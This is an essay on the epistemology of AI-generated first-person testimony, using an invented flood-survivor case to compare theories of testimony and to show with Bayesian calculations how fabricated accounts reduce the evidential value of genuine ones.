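# Synthetic First-Person Testimony and the Epistemology of Trusting Witnesses

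## What synthetic first-person testimony is

Synthetic first-person testimony is AI-generated text, audio or video in which someone appears to report what they saw or suffered, although no such person is making the report. Examples include a product review attributed to a customer who never existed and a recording that uses a politician's cloned voice to recount a meeting the politician never described. The subject draws on the philosophy of testimony, which concerns what entitles people to believe what others tell them, and on the practice of checking witnesses in courts, newsrooms and advertising.

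In an invented example, a river floods a town, and a charity posts this on its website under a woman's name: "The water came over the sill a little after four. I carried my son upstairs and went back for my mother, and by then I couldn't get the kitchen door open."

The woman might have typed those sentences herself. Or she might have told her story over the phone to a volunteer, who gave the notes to a language model. She then read the draft, corrected "three" to "four" and agreed to put her name to it. A third possibility is that the woman doesn't exist, and the volunteer asked the model for a moving paragraph by a flood survivor, made up a name and posted the result. A visitor to the website sees the same two sentences in all three cases.

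### Testimony, attribution and adoption

A person gives testimony by telling others that something is so, as a reason for them to believe it. The word is associated with courtrooms in everyday English, but philosophers use it for spoken and written reports in any setting, including newspapers and the internet, as Elizabeth Fricker's *Testimony* (2004) explains. They disagree about what else a report needs to count as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an influential definition by C. A. J. Coady. Coady requires that the statement be evidence for what it states and that the speaker offer it as evidence, that the speaker have the competence or authority to state it truly, and that the statement bear on an open question and go to people who need evidence on it. Critics reply that a crank who tells you humans spontaneously combust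 all the time has still testified, even though his testimony is worthless.

Jennifer Lackey answers by defining testimony separately for speakers and hearers. An act is testimony for the speaker if she reasonably intends it to convey information, and for the hearer if he reasonably takes it as conveying information. The distinction is useful for the made-up survivor because visitors to the charity's page reasonably believe they are hearing from a woman in a flooded house, but there is no woman who intends to tell them anything.

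A first-person account is testimony about what the speaker saw, did or suffered. Anyone with access to a gauge can report how far the river rose, but only the person who pushed at the kitchen door can report at first hand that it wouldn't open. A testimonial is a first-person endorsement or complaint used to persuade, as in advertising or campaigning. The survivor's paragraph becomes a testimonial if it appears above a "donate" button.

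Attribution is the claim, stated or implied, that a particular person stands behind an account. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a promotional message is an endorsement if consumers are likely to believe that it reflects the opinions or experiences of someone other than the advertiser, whatever the advertiser intended. So a golfer who hits a brand of ball in a commercial without speaking has endorsed it, and so has an actor who reads "the best machine I have ever tried" from a script. Two unnamed shoppers chatting about a detergent in an obviously fictional scene have not endorsed it.

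In adoption, a real person reads, corrects and takes responsibility for words that someone or something else drafted. The standard tools for thinking about it come from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in *Forms of Talk* (1981) divided the "speaker" into an animator, who physically produces the words; an author, who selects the sentiments and the wording; and a principal, who is committed to what the words say. One person often fills all three roles, but *Participation* (2004) gives the exception of a head of state, who is the principal of a statement that a speechwriter wrote and a press secretary reads out.

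The woman who corrected the draft is its principal, though a machine wrote most of it. In the made-up case, there is no principal. The charity may well be to blame for posting the testimony, but it has not claimed to be the person who was in the kitchen.

Adopting a draft makes a person responsible for it but doesn't make her a witness. A head of state can make a policy her own by signing it, but someone who signs testimony must already have had the experience it describes and must check the draft against that experience. The Federal Trade Commission applies the same principle to advertising. If an advertisement represents that an endorser uses the product, the endorser must have been a user when giving the endorsement.

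Institutions differ on how much drafting a witness can adopt. The Commission lets advertisers reword an endorsement, provided they don't distort it or present it as the endorser's exact words. Courts are stricter. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper on civil courts in England and Wales, distinguishes "administrative uses" (transcription, spelling and formatting), which lawyers need not declare, from the use of AI to generate evidence. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation*, the proposed declaration for trial witness evidence would confirm that nobody had used AI even to edit or rephrase it. The flood survivor who corrected "three" to "four" could not honestly make that declaration, even if her whole statement were true and she were accountable for every word.

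The strict line has some merit. Approving a fluent draft is easier than remembering, and people may approve details they would never have volunteered. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a tension in the design of AI writing assistants, where the help that saves effort can also weaken the writer's sense of being the author. People can be responsible for a text without that sense, since most feel little ownership of a form letter they have signed and are bound by it anyway. Still, a witness who hardly recognises the words as her own is less likely to notice a mistake in them.

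### Sorting the cases

Cases of synthetic first-person testimony differ mainly in whether the supposed speaker exists and vouches for the words, and whether the audience knows how the words were made.

| Case | Does the person exist and stand behind the words? | Is the audience told? | Synthetic first-person testimony? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real living person who never approved the account | Exists, but does not stand behind it | Usually not | Yes |
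| Dead person | Existed, but can no longer approve or correct anything | Sometimes | Yes, if presented as the person's own report; borderline if labelled as a re-creation |
| Invented person passed off as real | No | No | Yes |
| Composite of several real people | Each may stand behind a part, nobody behind the whole | Sometimes | Yes, if presented as one person's report |
| Openly labelled fiction | No, and nobody pretends otherwise | Yes | No |
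| AI help for a genuine witness | Yes, once the witness has adopted the words | Sometimes | No |

The questions are independent. If the volunteer had labelled the invented paragraph as AI-written, that would have helped readers, but there would still have been no survivor. If the real survivor never mentions that a model helped her, she has withheld something about the method, but she is still a witness. In *Something AI Should Tell You*, Fisher (2024) argues that people have several interests in identifying synthetic content, some to do with knowledge and some with respecting individual expression, and that together these justify labelling it. A label only helps if people notice it. The Federal Trade Commission wants disclosures to be "difficult to miss", and judges an advertisement aimed at older people by what older people would see and hear.

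Composites are probably the kind of synthetic testimony most likely to tempt honest people. A charity that wants to protect its clients might merge five interviews into one voice. Every sentence would be true of somebody, but no one would have experienced everything in the account. Readers who think it describes a single household's experience of the night will misjudge how much one family went through, and none of the five interviewees could answer questions about the whole account.

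A labelled re-creation of a dead person is usually most accurately described as somebody living, often a relative, saying what they think the dead person would have said. This can be sincere testimony about the living person's own beliefs, but it can't be a report from the dead person.

### How a machine produces an account

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. They then train it further on selected dialogues and on human judgements of which answers are better. The original text includes many diaries, memoirs and interviews, so a model asked for a flood survivor's story writes something like what flood survivors write.

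Language models can have a strong tendency to write in a human voice even when nobody asks for one. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a small open model, the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, 25 times for a diary entry written as itself. In 24 of the entries, it described a human's day, with walks by a river and waking to birdsong. When asked for the diary of a fictional AI, the same model produced AI content in 12 of 25 entries. Šekrst leaves open what much larger assistants would do with the first request. That question hardly matters for invented witnesses, because the user has asked for a human character.

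A few lines of instruction are enough to produce synthetic first-person testimony. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 in text conversations with human interrogators. In some runs, a "persona" prompt told the model to write as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang, though neither model had ever been young or spent time online.

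Voice generators learn from recordings how written words sound, and many can imitate a particular speaker from a sample. Video generators commonly start from random noise and gradually refine it into frames that fit a description or a photograph. A video can also combine real pictures with fake sound, according to an article at Just Security, a forum on law and policy. For example, genuine footage of a flooded street could be paired with the generated voice of an invented survivor.

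Whether a machine can itself be a witness is a separate question. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds that mainstream theories rule this out on the grounds that machines lack intentions, can't be held to standards of rationality and responsibility, and are not proper objects of trust. Freiman proposes a distinct category, "AI-testimony", for what people learn from machines that converse. A navigation system that announces a road closure without posing as a driver who got stuck might belong in this category.

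### False accounts and unattested ones

The made-up paragraph is unattested, meaning that nobody is actually reporting the events in it, but it could still be true. Somewhere in the town, the water may well have come over a kitchen sill a little after four while a woman carried her son upstairs. The paragraph would then describe real events, even though there was no witness behind it. An account can also be attested but false, as often happens when real witnesses misremember or lie.

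The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a similar, older case from Sanford Goldberg. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. Fred, acting out of character, has made this up, but Barney happens to have been there. Wilma's belief is true and she wasn't careless in forming it, yet most people hesitate to say that she knows where Barney was. The invented survivor's readers are worse off than Wilma, because she can at least go back to Fred and ask how he knew.

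In both cases, the connection between the event and the words is missing. Šekrst, writing about chatbots' claims to be conscious, borrows a general condition from the epistemology of testimony, that a report is evidence for a state of affairs only if that state of affairs helped cause the report. Someone who tells you it is raining gives you evidence because the rain is part of why they spoke. You learn nothing about today's weather from an old recording of someone saying the same sentence. One way to test for the connection is to ask what would have been written if the event had not happened. If the water had stopped at the doorstep, the real woman would have written something else, but the model would have produced the same paragraph in response to the volunteer's request.

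If the volunteer had typed the official flood times into the request, however, "a little after four" would depend on the facts, by way of the volunteer. Readers could then learn something true about the timing, but they would be learning it second-hand from a volunteer with a table of gauge readings while believing it came from a woman in her kitchen. The jammed door would still be made up. So an unattested account presented as real always contains at least one falsehood, the attribution, even if the rest is accurate.

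### Priors, likelihood ratios and defeaters

Three terms from probability and philosophy make it easier to say what such an account does to a reader's beliefs. A prior probability is how likely you take something to be before you hear the report. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the event happened than if it did not. Multiply the prior odds by the ratio and you have the new odds. Say one house in ten on a street flooded, and a resident is 18 times likelier to report a flooded kitchen if hers did flood than if it didn't:

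1:9 × 18 = 2:1

The neighbour's word has raised the probability from one in ten to two in three. The volunteer would have posted the made-up survivor's paragraph whether or not any particular kitchen flooded, so for that kitchen the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:9. But the ratio depends on the claim. If the charity only posts such paragraphs after real floods, this one is still some evidence that the town had a flood.

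A defeater is a reason that cancels or weakens the justification for a belief. The main theories of why hearers may believe witnesses differ in many ways, but they agree that an undefeated defeater removes the justification. Some defeaters are reasons to think the story is false, such as a photograph showing that the street was dry at half past four. Others, such as the discovery that no survivor wrote the paragraph, show that the story has no connection to the event, which leaves the event as likely as it was before anyone read about it.

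Learning that a machine produced the words does not always have this effect. Freiman cites Elizabeth Fricker, who calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a live person making statements but are not. A passenger who learns that the voice is automated loses no reason to believe the train time, because the railway is responsible for the announcement and the passenger never relied on the voice having seen the train. Readers of the survivor's paragraph, however, relied on her having been in the kitchen. When they learn that she doesn't exist, they lose their reason to believe that the door jammed, though they have learned nothing to suggest that the kitchen stayed dry.

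## Why a hearer may believe a witness

Visitors to the charity's website have never met the flood survivor and can't inspect her kitchen. They take her word that the door jammed. Philosophers have three main explanations of how that can be reasonable. Reductionists hold that hearers need positive reasons to believe a speaker, and that these reasons can't themselves come from testimony. Non-reductionists hold that hearers may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Defenders of the assurance view hold that the speaker gives hearers a reason to believe her by taking responsibility for the truth of what she says. All three groups would agree that something is missing when the survivor is invented, but would disagree about what.

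### Reductionism

The classic reductionist argument comes from David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume argues that nobody can tell just by examining one event that another must go with it, so people have to learn from experience which events go together. This applies to a witness's report and the event it describes, so a hearer's confidence in witnesses can come only from having found that reports usually match the facts. Hume adds that experience has taught us that people have fairly good memories, are generally inclined to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when caught in a falsehood. Without those discoveries, he writes, we "should never repose the least confidence in human testimony".

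Confidence that rests on experience comes in degrees. Hume tells hearers to be wary when witnesses contradict one another, are few, have a doubtful character or an interest in the matter, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. Hearers should also be warier the more unusual the event. His rule for miracles is that no testimony can establish one unless the falsehood of the testimony would be even more miraculous. In modern terms, a report makes an event more likely than not only if

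P(report and event) > P(report and no event)

People commonly report flooded kitchens after a flood, and inventing a convincing report used to take some trouble, so such a report was usually more likely to be true than fabricated. Easier fabrication raises the probability that a report is false.

In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady objected that hardly anyone has the experience Hume describes. People have checked very little of what others have told them about history, medicine or biology, and much of that checking relies on testimony too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a hearer who confirms Alice's report by asking Bill, and then needs Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable, in a chain that either leads back to Alice or never ends.

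Many later reductionists avoid the problem by defending a narrower claim. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), argues against the thesis that a hearer may assume, without evidence, that an arbitrary speaker is trustworthy. She thinks the hearer needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this occasion, but doesn't have to show that testimony in general is reliable. The hearer gets these grounds partly by monitoring the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you may also know that he has been right about such things before, because you visited and saw the dogs.

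A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to check many of her parents' reports, so she has no such grounds for believing them. Yet she surely learns from them that the stove is hot and that her grandmother lives in Leeds. In later work, Fricker replies that adults need positive reasons, but a child who is still developing may simply believe what she is told. This accounts for the child's knowledge but weakens the theory somewhat, because an adult's reasons for trusting people draw heavily on what she learned as a child, and so still rest partly on default trust.

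Monitoring may also be less useful than Fricker supposes. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) draws on psychological research into lie detection to argue that people who monitor speakers do no better than people who trust blindly. A reductionist can answer that hearers have evidence besides a speaker's manner. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, but she knows that people rarely have a reason to lie about where a hotel is.

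A reductionist has no track record on which to base trust in the invented flood survivor, because she has made no earlier reports that anyone could have checked. Readers can fall back on what they know about flood survivors in general, but that evidence comes from people who had been in floods. Hume's findings about human memory and shame don't apply to the source of her account either. The model has no memory of a flood and can't be shamed by exposure, and the volunteer who prompted it might well feel shame but has no memory of the kitchen described. Readers of a web page also can't watch a face or listen to a voice, and a model that has learned from real survivors' writing can reproduce an honest survivor's manner, including the small hesitations.

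A reader could still have good grounds for believing the paragraph. Suppose journalists had checked the charity's last 30 testimonials and found them all genuine. A reader who knows this has the kind of evidence Fricker wants. That evidence is about the charity's past practice, which changed with the 31st testimonial, its first fake, but a local reductionist should probably still call the reader justified in believing that testimonial.

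### Non-reductionism

Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought trust comes before experience. In a work of 1764 that appears in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argues that nature has given people two matching dispositions. The "principle of veracity" is a propensity to speak the truth. Even the greatest liars have it, because "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". On his view, people tell the truth unless something restrains them, and need some temptation to lie. The "principle of credulity" is a disposition to believe what others say.

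Reid's main evidence for innate credulity is that it is strongest in children. If people trusted testimony because experience had shown it to be reliable, they would trust it more as they gained experience, and small children would believe nobody. In fact, children believe nearly everything until someone deceives them, and adults are more selective. Reid adds that a child who waited for proof could never be taught anything. If hearers were not naturally inclined to believe, a man's testimony would have "no more authority than his dreams", which may be true or false, but nobody believes them just because he dreamed them.

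This argument is better at explaining where credulity comes from than at showing that it is justified, since an inborn habit could still be a bad one. Reid's justification is that a benevolent Creator gave us credulity because other people are mostly truthful. Later non-reductionists have tried to justify it by argument alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists Coady and Tyler Burge among those who offer a priori reasons to accept testimony, meaning reasons that don't depend on observing how often people tell the truth.

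Coady imagines a community whose reports hardly ever match the facts. A visitor trying to learn its language could not connect any sentence with the circumstances in which people use it, so she could never learn what the sentences mean. She would not even have grounds for calling them reports. Coady concludes that where people have a practice of testimony at all, a good deal of it must be true. But this conclusion is about testimony as a whole. English would remain intelligible even if every testimonial on every charity's website were false, so the argument gives a reader little reason to believe any particular one.

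In *Content Preservation* (1993), Burge argues that a hearer is entitled to accept what someone intelligibly presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. His argument applies to single messages. If a hearer can understand a message, then on the face of it the message comes from a rational source. Because the aim of reason is truth, a rational source is, on the face of it, a source of truth.

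Critics say default trust permits gullibility. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, containing a report that hungry tigers have eaten several of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but she has no reason to believe it either, since she doesn't know whether the aliens write in English, keep honest diaries or write ironically. Lackey thinks believing it would be irrational.

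Some non-reductionists disagree about the notebook. Green, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that perception faces the same difficulty. Someone who is suddenly transported to a strange room and seems to see objects through a window can't rule out that the window is a screen showing something far away, but we don't usually require people to rule that out before they believe what they see. Goldberg and Henderson concede more by requiring hearers to stay alert for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. That removes much of the gullibility, but it brings non-reductionism so close to Fricker's position that it is hard to tell whether the two sides still disagree about anything except the label.

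The charity's paragraph, like the alien notebook, is fluent English from a source about which the reader knows nothing. Readers of the paragraph think its source is an ordinary woman, but it lacks the normal speaker that non-reductionism requires. Reid's default works because the hearer's disposition to believe is matched by the speaker's disposition to tell the truth. A model will invent a flooded kitchen on request, without the motive a person would need. Burge's first step also fails, because being intelligible is no longer a sign that a rational being is reporting something. The volunteer is rational, as were the people who wrote the diaries and memoirs in the training data, but none of them was in a position to know what happened in this kitchen.

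On a non-reductionist account, the reader was entitled to believe the paragraph until she learned of a reason to doubt it. She can lose that entitlement without finding out that this paragraph is fake, if she learns that charities often post testimony from invented survivors.

### The assurance view

Reductionists and non-reductionists both treat the speaker as a more or less reliable source of information. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), argues that this leaves out the difference between believing a statement and believing the person who makes it. Faulkner (2021), in *The exchange of words*, a review of Moran's later book of that name, explains that if a speaker's word mattered only as a sign of what she believes, it would be better to scan her brain than to talk to her. But a scan showing that someone is sorry is no substitute for an apology, because in apologising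 she takes responsibility for what she did. Moran thinks telling is similar. The speaker wants her audience to believe her and to recognise that she wants this. They can treat her intention as a reason for belief because they see her as taking responsibility for the truth of what she says.

Moran contrasts assurance with ordinary evidence. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, an article in a student journal, recounts his example from Antonioni's film *Blow-Up*, in which a photographer takes pictures of a couple in a park and later finds that one picture seems to show the man's corpse in the bushes. The photograph is evidence of a death whatever the photographer meant to do, whereas an assurance counts only because the speaker meant to give it.

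On Hinchman's (2005) definition in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, a speaker tells a hearer something if the hearer recognises that, in asserting it, she intends him to gain a reason to believe it through this very recognition. Suppose she sees that he needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. If he doesn't regard her word as any reason to believe it, he slights her by refusing her invitation to trust her. A bystander who overhears and stays unconvinced doesn't slight anyone. The hearer can also doubt the time without doubting her, for instance if he saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post. If someone challenges the hearer, he is entitled to demand a reason from her, and she has wronged him if she can't produce one.

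Taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it any more probable. Lackey makes this objection with the example of an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, hidden nearby, overhears. You and Evelyn know the same things about your friend and are equally good judges of what people say. Your friend has given only you an assurance, yet it's hard to see how your belief could be better supported than Evelyn's.

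According to Faulkner, Moran replies that the reasons supporting the hearer's belief are the speaker's own knowledge or justified beliefs, which she makes available to the hearer by telling. Her assurance was never meant to be extra evidence. Moran adds that hearers have to recognise an act of telling before they can ask whether the speaker is reliable. If a crackling fire happened to make a noise that sounded like "the rain has stopped", nobody would wonder whether the fire was sincere.

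This seems to concede that Evelyn's belief is as well supported as yours, but she has no claim on the speaker. If you walk to the shop and find it shut, you can complain to your friend, and Evelyn can't. Accountability also indirectly makes what people say more likely to be true, because they take more care when they expect complaints. Evelyn benefits from that care too, and a reductionist can count it as ordinary evidence, much as Hume counted shame.

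Faulkner is sympathetic to Moran but thinks his account is incomplete. Liars also present themselves as taking responsibility, and hearers know it, so hearers need some reason to take a speaker at face value. If the reason is a belief that she is trustworthy, that belief needs support, which returns us to Hume and Reid. Faulkner appeals instead to an attitude of trust, which speakers invite and expect. This describes how friends talk fairly well, but it is less convincing for a stranger's paragraph above a "donate" button, where a sensible reader might want a reason for the attitude.

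On the assurance view, nobody can be held responsible for the truth of the charity's account of what happened in the kitchen. The woman doesn't exist, so there is no intention for readers to recognise, and they have accepted an invitation that nobody issued. A real witness could still invite readers' trust through a website, since Hinchman allows that a speaker can address all the readers of a journal. The charity lied when it told readers that a survivor gave this account, and it is accountable for that lie. But if a reader asks how anyone knows that the door jammed, the charity can only admit that it doesn't know.

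### Learning from statements

Lackey holds that hearers learn from what speakers say, whatever the speakers believe. She rejects the view that testimony can only pass knowledge on, which would mean that a hearer can't come to know something from a speaker who doesn't know it. Defenders of this view often compare testimony with memory. They think you can't learn from someone what she never knew, just as you can't remember what you never knew.

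Her best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but whose religious commitments stop her believing them. She nevertheless teaches her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it. Her pupils believe her and seem to come to know it. If so, a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it.

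A defender of transmission might reply that the textbook authors had the knowledge and Stella merely carried it. That reply doesn't fit another of Lackey's cases, in which the speaker isn't passing on anyone else's knowledge. An optometrist wrongly tells Persia that eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours, and she has no reason to doubt him. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and tells her friend Fred. Persia should not have trusted her eyes after what the optometrist said, so she doesn't know that there was a badger. Fred has heard nothing about the drops and has good reason to think Persia reliable, and Lackey argues that he does know.

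If Lackey is right, the fact that a model doesn't believe what it writes isn't enough reason to reject its account. Stella doesn't believe what she teaches either. Her pupils can learn from her because what she says follows textbooks based on evidence about human ancestry, and Fred can learn from Persia because her eyes were working.

A first-person account is much harder to defend in this way. If Stella told the class that she had once dug up a *Homo erectus* skull herself, and she hadn't, no textbook could make her statement reliable. Likewise, if nobody who was there has told the volunteer or the model about the kitchen door, the sentence about it has no source.

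### When the account happens to be true

Suppose that, by coincidence, everything in the invented paragraph really happened to a woman in the town. Her door jammed, and she carried her son upstairs first. It would be strange to say that readers know this, since the paragraph would have read the same if none of it had happened. But the theories differ on whether readers are justified in believing it.

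A non-reductionist will say that the readers are justified in believing the testimonial, provided they had no reason for doubt. A reductionist will say that a reader who knew about the charity's 30 genuine testimonials is justified, but that one who had never heard of the charity is not. A defender of the assurance view will say that neither reader had a testimonial reason to begin with, because nobody told them about the kitchen from experience. Lackey requires both that the hearer have some positive reasons and that the report be reliable, so on her account even the careful reader isn't justified, though the reader isn't at fault. The coincidence doesn't affect any of these verdicts, which would be the same if every word were false.

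The verdicts change if the volunteer typed the official flood times into the request, so that "a little after four" came from a gauge. Lackey can allow that readers learn the time. Philosophers who hold that a hearer inherits the speaker's evidence could say that the readers' belief rests on the gauge readings. A reductionist has more trouble, because the readers' reasons for believing were reasons to trust a resident's memory, and no resident's memory was involved. A defender of the assurance view could say that the charity has vouched for the time, but the readers were trusting somebody else.

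The theories differ most clearly in the case of a real survivor whom the charity never consulted about publication. Suppose she told her story to the volunteer over the phone, a model turned the notes into an accurate paragraph, and the charity posted it under her name without showing it to her. Every sentence is true and based on what happened. By Lackey's standards, the paragraph can be a reliable statement from which readers learn about the flood, and a reductionist who knows that the charity takes careful notes can largely agree.

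But the woman told only the volunteer. Readers are in Evelyn's position, except that they think the woman was speaking to them. If a journalist challenges the account, she may have to defend wording she has never seen. An epistemologist who cares only whether readers form true and well-founded beliefs would find little wrong here. Moran and Hinchman can explain why the charity was wrong to give her word without asking her.

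### Whether a machine can testify

In the flood case, the model writes as a human character. A machine can also report something as itself, such as when a navigation system announces a closed road. Philosophers disagree about whether such a report is testimony. The usual objections, that a machine lacks intentions and can't be held responsible, matter most under the assurance view. Reductionists have less reason to object, because people can check a machine's track record as they would a person's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a testifier could in principle be a reliable robot without free will. Lackey's definition of testimony for the hearer would also cover the navigation system's announcement.

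Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller suggested a compromise in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), before Freiman proposed "AI-testimony" as a separate category. They call a device's output "quasi-testimony" when it resembles testimony and meets similar norms, but they insist that people and machines still differ. They wrote that machines follow scripts and can't easily move to a new context, which is no longer true of language models. They also wrote that a human testifier has moral worth, which matters in the survivor's case because readers feel, among other things, a duty to take her seriously.

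In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) set aside the dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs and communicative intentions. They argue that what matters for ethics and safety is how the systems affect people and other AI agents. In their view, a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. They want trustworthy systems to show competence, be open to being proved wrong and behave with intellectual virtue. This is a sensible standard for a system that answers medical questions, where others can check the answers. It gives no reason to believe an invented eyewitness, because a model can be right about nearly everything on record and still have no access to an unrecorded event in someone's kitchen.

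*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) explains how a model's output can draw on human testimony without having the same standing. It distinguishes two ways in which the facts can constrain what a system produces. In "derivative answerability", a model inherits traces that people's past reports, and others' corrections to them, left in the training text. "Live answerability" requires a current route by which a new mismatch between the output and the facts can affect what the system produces. Reynolds gives the example of "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence means the same thing whether an instrument or a model produces it, but it is strongly answerable if it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and standards that would expose an error, and weakly answerable if a model produces it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports.

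By this standard, the survivor's paragraph may be quite a good guide to floods in general. Water does come over sills, and people do go back for their mothers, and the model learned this from the accounts of people who were there. But it learned nothing about this house, so if the door in fact opened easily, that could not have affected the paragraph.

Models' reports about themselves raise a similar problem. Šekrst argues that such a report must meet a condition of causation and also one of reference, which requires the word "I" to refer to the machine producing the statement. Šekrst followed two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through 66 stages of their initial training, and OLMo 2 through the later stages that turned it into an assistant. The standard sentences in which a chatbot denies being conscious were almost absent from the enormous body of initial training text,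 but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers chose afterwards. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence about the machine's inner states than a trained claim to be conscious. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the findings may not carry over to today's leading systems, but the two conditions apply to a system of any size.

The survivor's paragraph fails the reference condition even more plainly, since "my son" and "my mother" refer to nobody. A different language model, connected to a water sensor on the sill, still could not truthfully write "I carried my son upstairs", but it could report that the water reached the sill at seven minutes past four. Anyone could check that report against the sensor and correct it. People could learn the time from the report on both Lackey's view and a reductionist's.

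## How fabricated accounts weaken honest ones

A made-up account can mislead the people who read it. It can also give them, and people who never saw it, a good reason to doubt a real survivor. That reason grows stronger as fakes become more common, and even a few can justify much more doubt.

### A single account

Suppose a rumour goes round the flooded town that volunteers at the emergency shelter turned a family away. One resident thinks there is a 10% chance that this happened, which is odds of 1:9. If it did happen, there is a probability of 0.5 that the mother posts an account of it online. If it didn't, there is still a probability of 0.02 that somebody posts one in good faith, perhaps after seeing a family leave and misunderstanding why. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5/0.02, or 25. Multiplying the odds by it, which is Bayes' rule in its odds form, gives:

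1:9 × 25 = 25:9

Since 25/(25 + 9) is about 0.74, reading the account should raise her belief from 10% to 74%.

Now add a fabricator. He has a grudge against the council and access to a language model, and there is a probability of 0.2 that he posts a mother's account whether or not anyone was turned away. The resident can't tell his work from the real thing. If the event happened, she will find no account only if the mother and the fabricator both stay silent, so the probability that she finds at least one is

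1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6

If the event didn't happen, the probability is

1 − (0.98 × 0.8) = 0.216

The likelihood ratio is now 0.6/0.216, or about 2.78, and the odds become

1:9 × 2.78 = 2.78:9

That is a probability of about 24%.

Suppose the volunteers really did turn the family away, and the account on the resident's screen is the mother's own. The mother is as honest as she was in the first calculation, her memory is as good, and she has written the same words. Yet the resident, who was right to think the story probably true when there was no fabricator, is now right to think it probably false.

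Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann give a general version of this calculation in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003). They assign each source a true positive rate (here 0.5) and a false positive rate (0.02), and call a source a randomiser if the two rates are equal, because its reports are no more informative than a coin flip. The fabricator is a randomiser. They also point out that a consistent liar, who reports an event only when it hasn't happened, is very reliable once you know her habits, since you can believe the opposite. This doesn't work with a fabricator, whose reports don't depend on what happened.

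The damage starts well before fakes become common:

| Chance that the fabricator posts | Likelihood ratio of an account | Belief after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 74% |
| 1% | 16.9 | 65% |
| 5% | 7.6 | 46% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 24% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 14% |

The mother's account was strong evidence because people rarely report such a thing when it hasn't happened. With a false positive rate of 2%, even a 1% chance of fabrication adds roughly one fake account for every two honest mistakes.

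In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis similarly argues that realistic fakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument using Fallis's comparison with snakes. Predators can tell from a coral snake's colouring that it is venomous, but some harmless king snakes have nearly the same colouring. Where these king snakes live, the colouring is a less reliable warning, even though coral snakes are just as venomous.

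The snake example suggests that the harm depends on how many mimics there are. Harris thinks this is not quite right, and gives the example of a genuine video of a politician using a slur. No fake version exists, but the politician's opponents were about to make one and dropped the plan when the real video appeared. A viewer could so easily have been fooled that her true belief doesn't seem to count as knowledge. But the mere possibility of faking can't be enough to undermine knowledge, or nobody could learn anything from photographs, or from people, who can always lie. Harris concludes that the harm depends on the propensity for convincing and relevant fakes to exist, which is a matter of motive as well as means. Few people would bother to fake a video of a politician uttering a platitude, for example. The 0.2 in the shelter example is likewise best read as the chance that somebody would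 post a fake. That chance lowers the value of the mother's account even if nobody posted one.

### Several witnesses

The traditional remedy for a doubtful witness is to find another one. Say three people who were queuing at the shelter each post an account, and each account taken alone has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the three are independent, the ratios multiply:

1:9 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125:9

This is about 93%. But if one person in the queue wrote all three under different names, they are worth one account:

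1:9 × 5 = 5:9

This is about 36%. If the author was a fabricator who would have written them anyway, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 10%.

Independence has a precise meaning here, and it is one of the things that Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) asks of a set of sources, along with how reliable they are and how well their information fits together. Let A be the event, and E₁ and E₂ the first and second reports of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the condition as two equations:

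P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

The equations require only that, once you know whether the event happened, the first report doesn't help you predict the second. The reports can still be related. Someone who has read one account from the queue should expect a second, because both are more likely if the event happened.

Bovens and Hartmann illustrate this with a detective story. One source says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that he used a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but that isn't impressive if the sources conferred first, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them reported what they inferred from it. Independent sources report what they have observed themselves, uninfluenced by one another.

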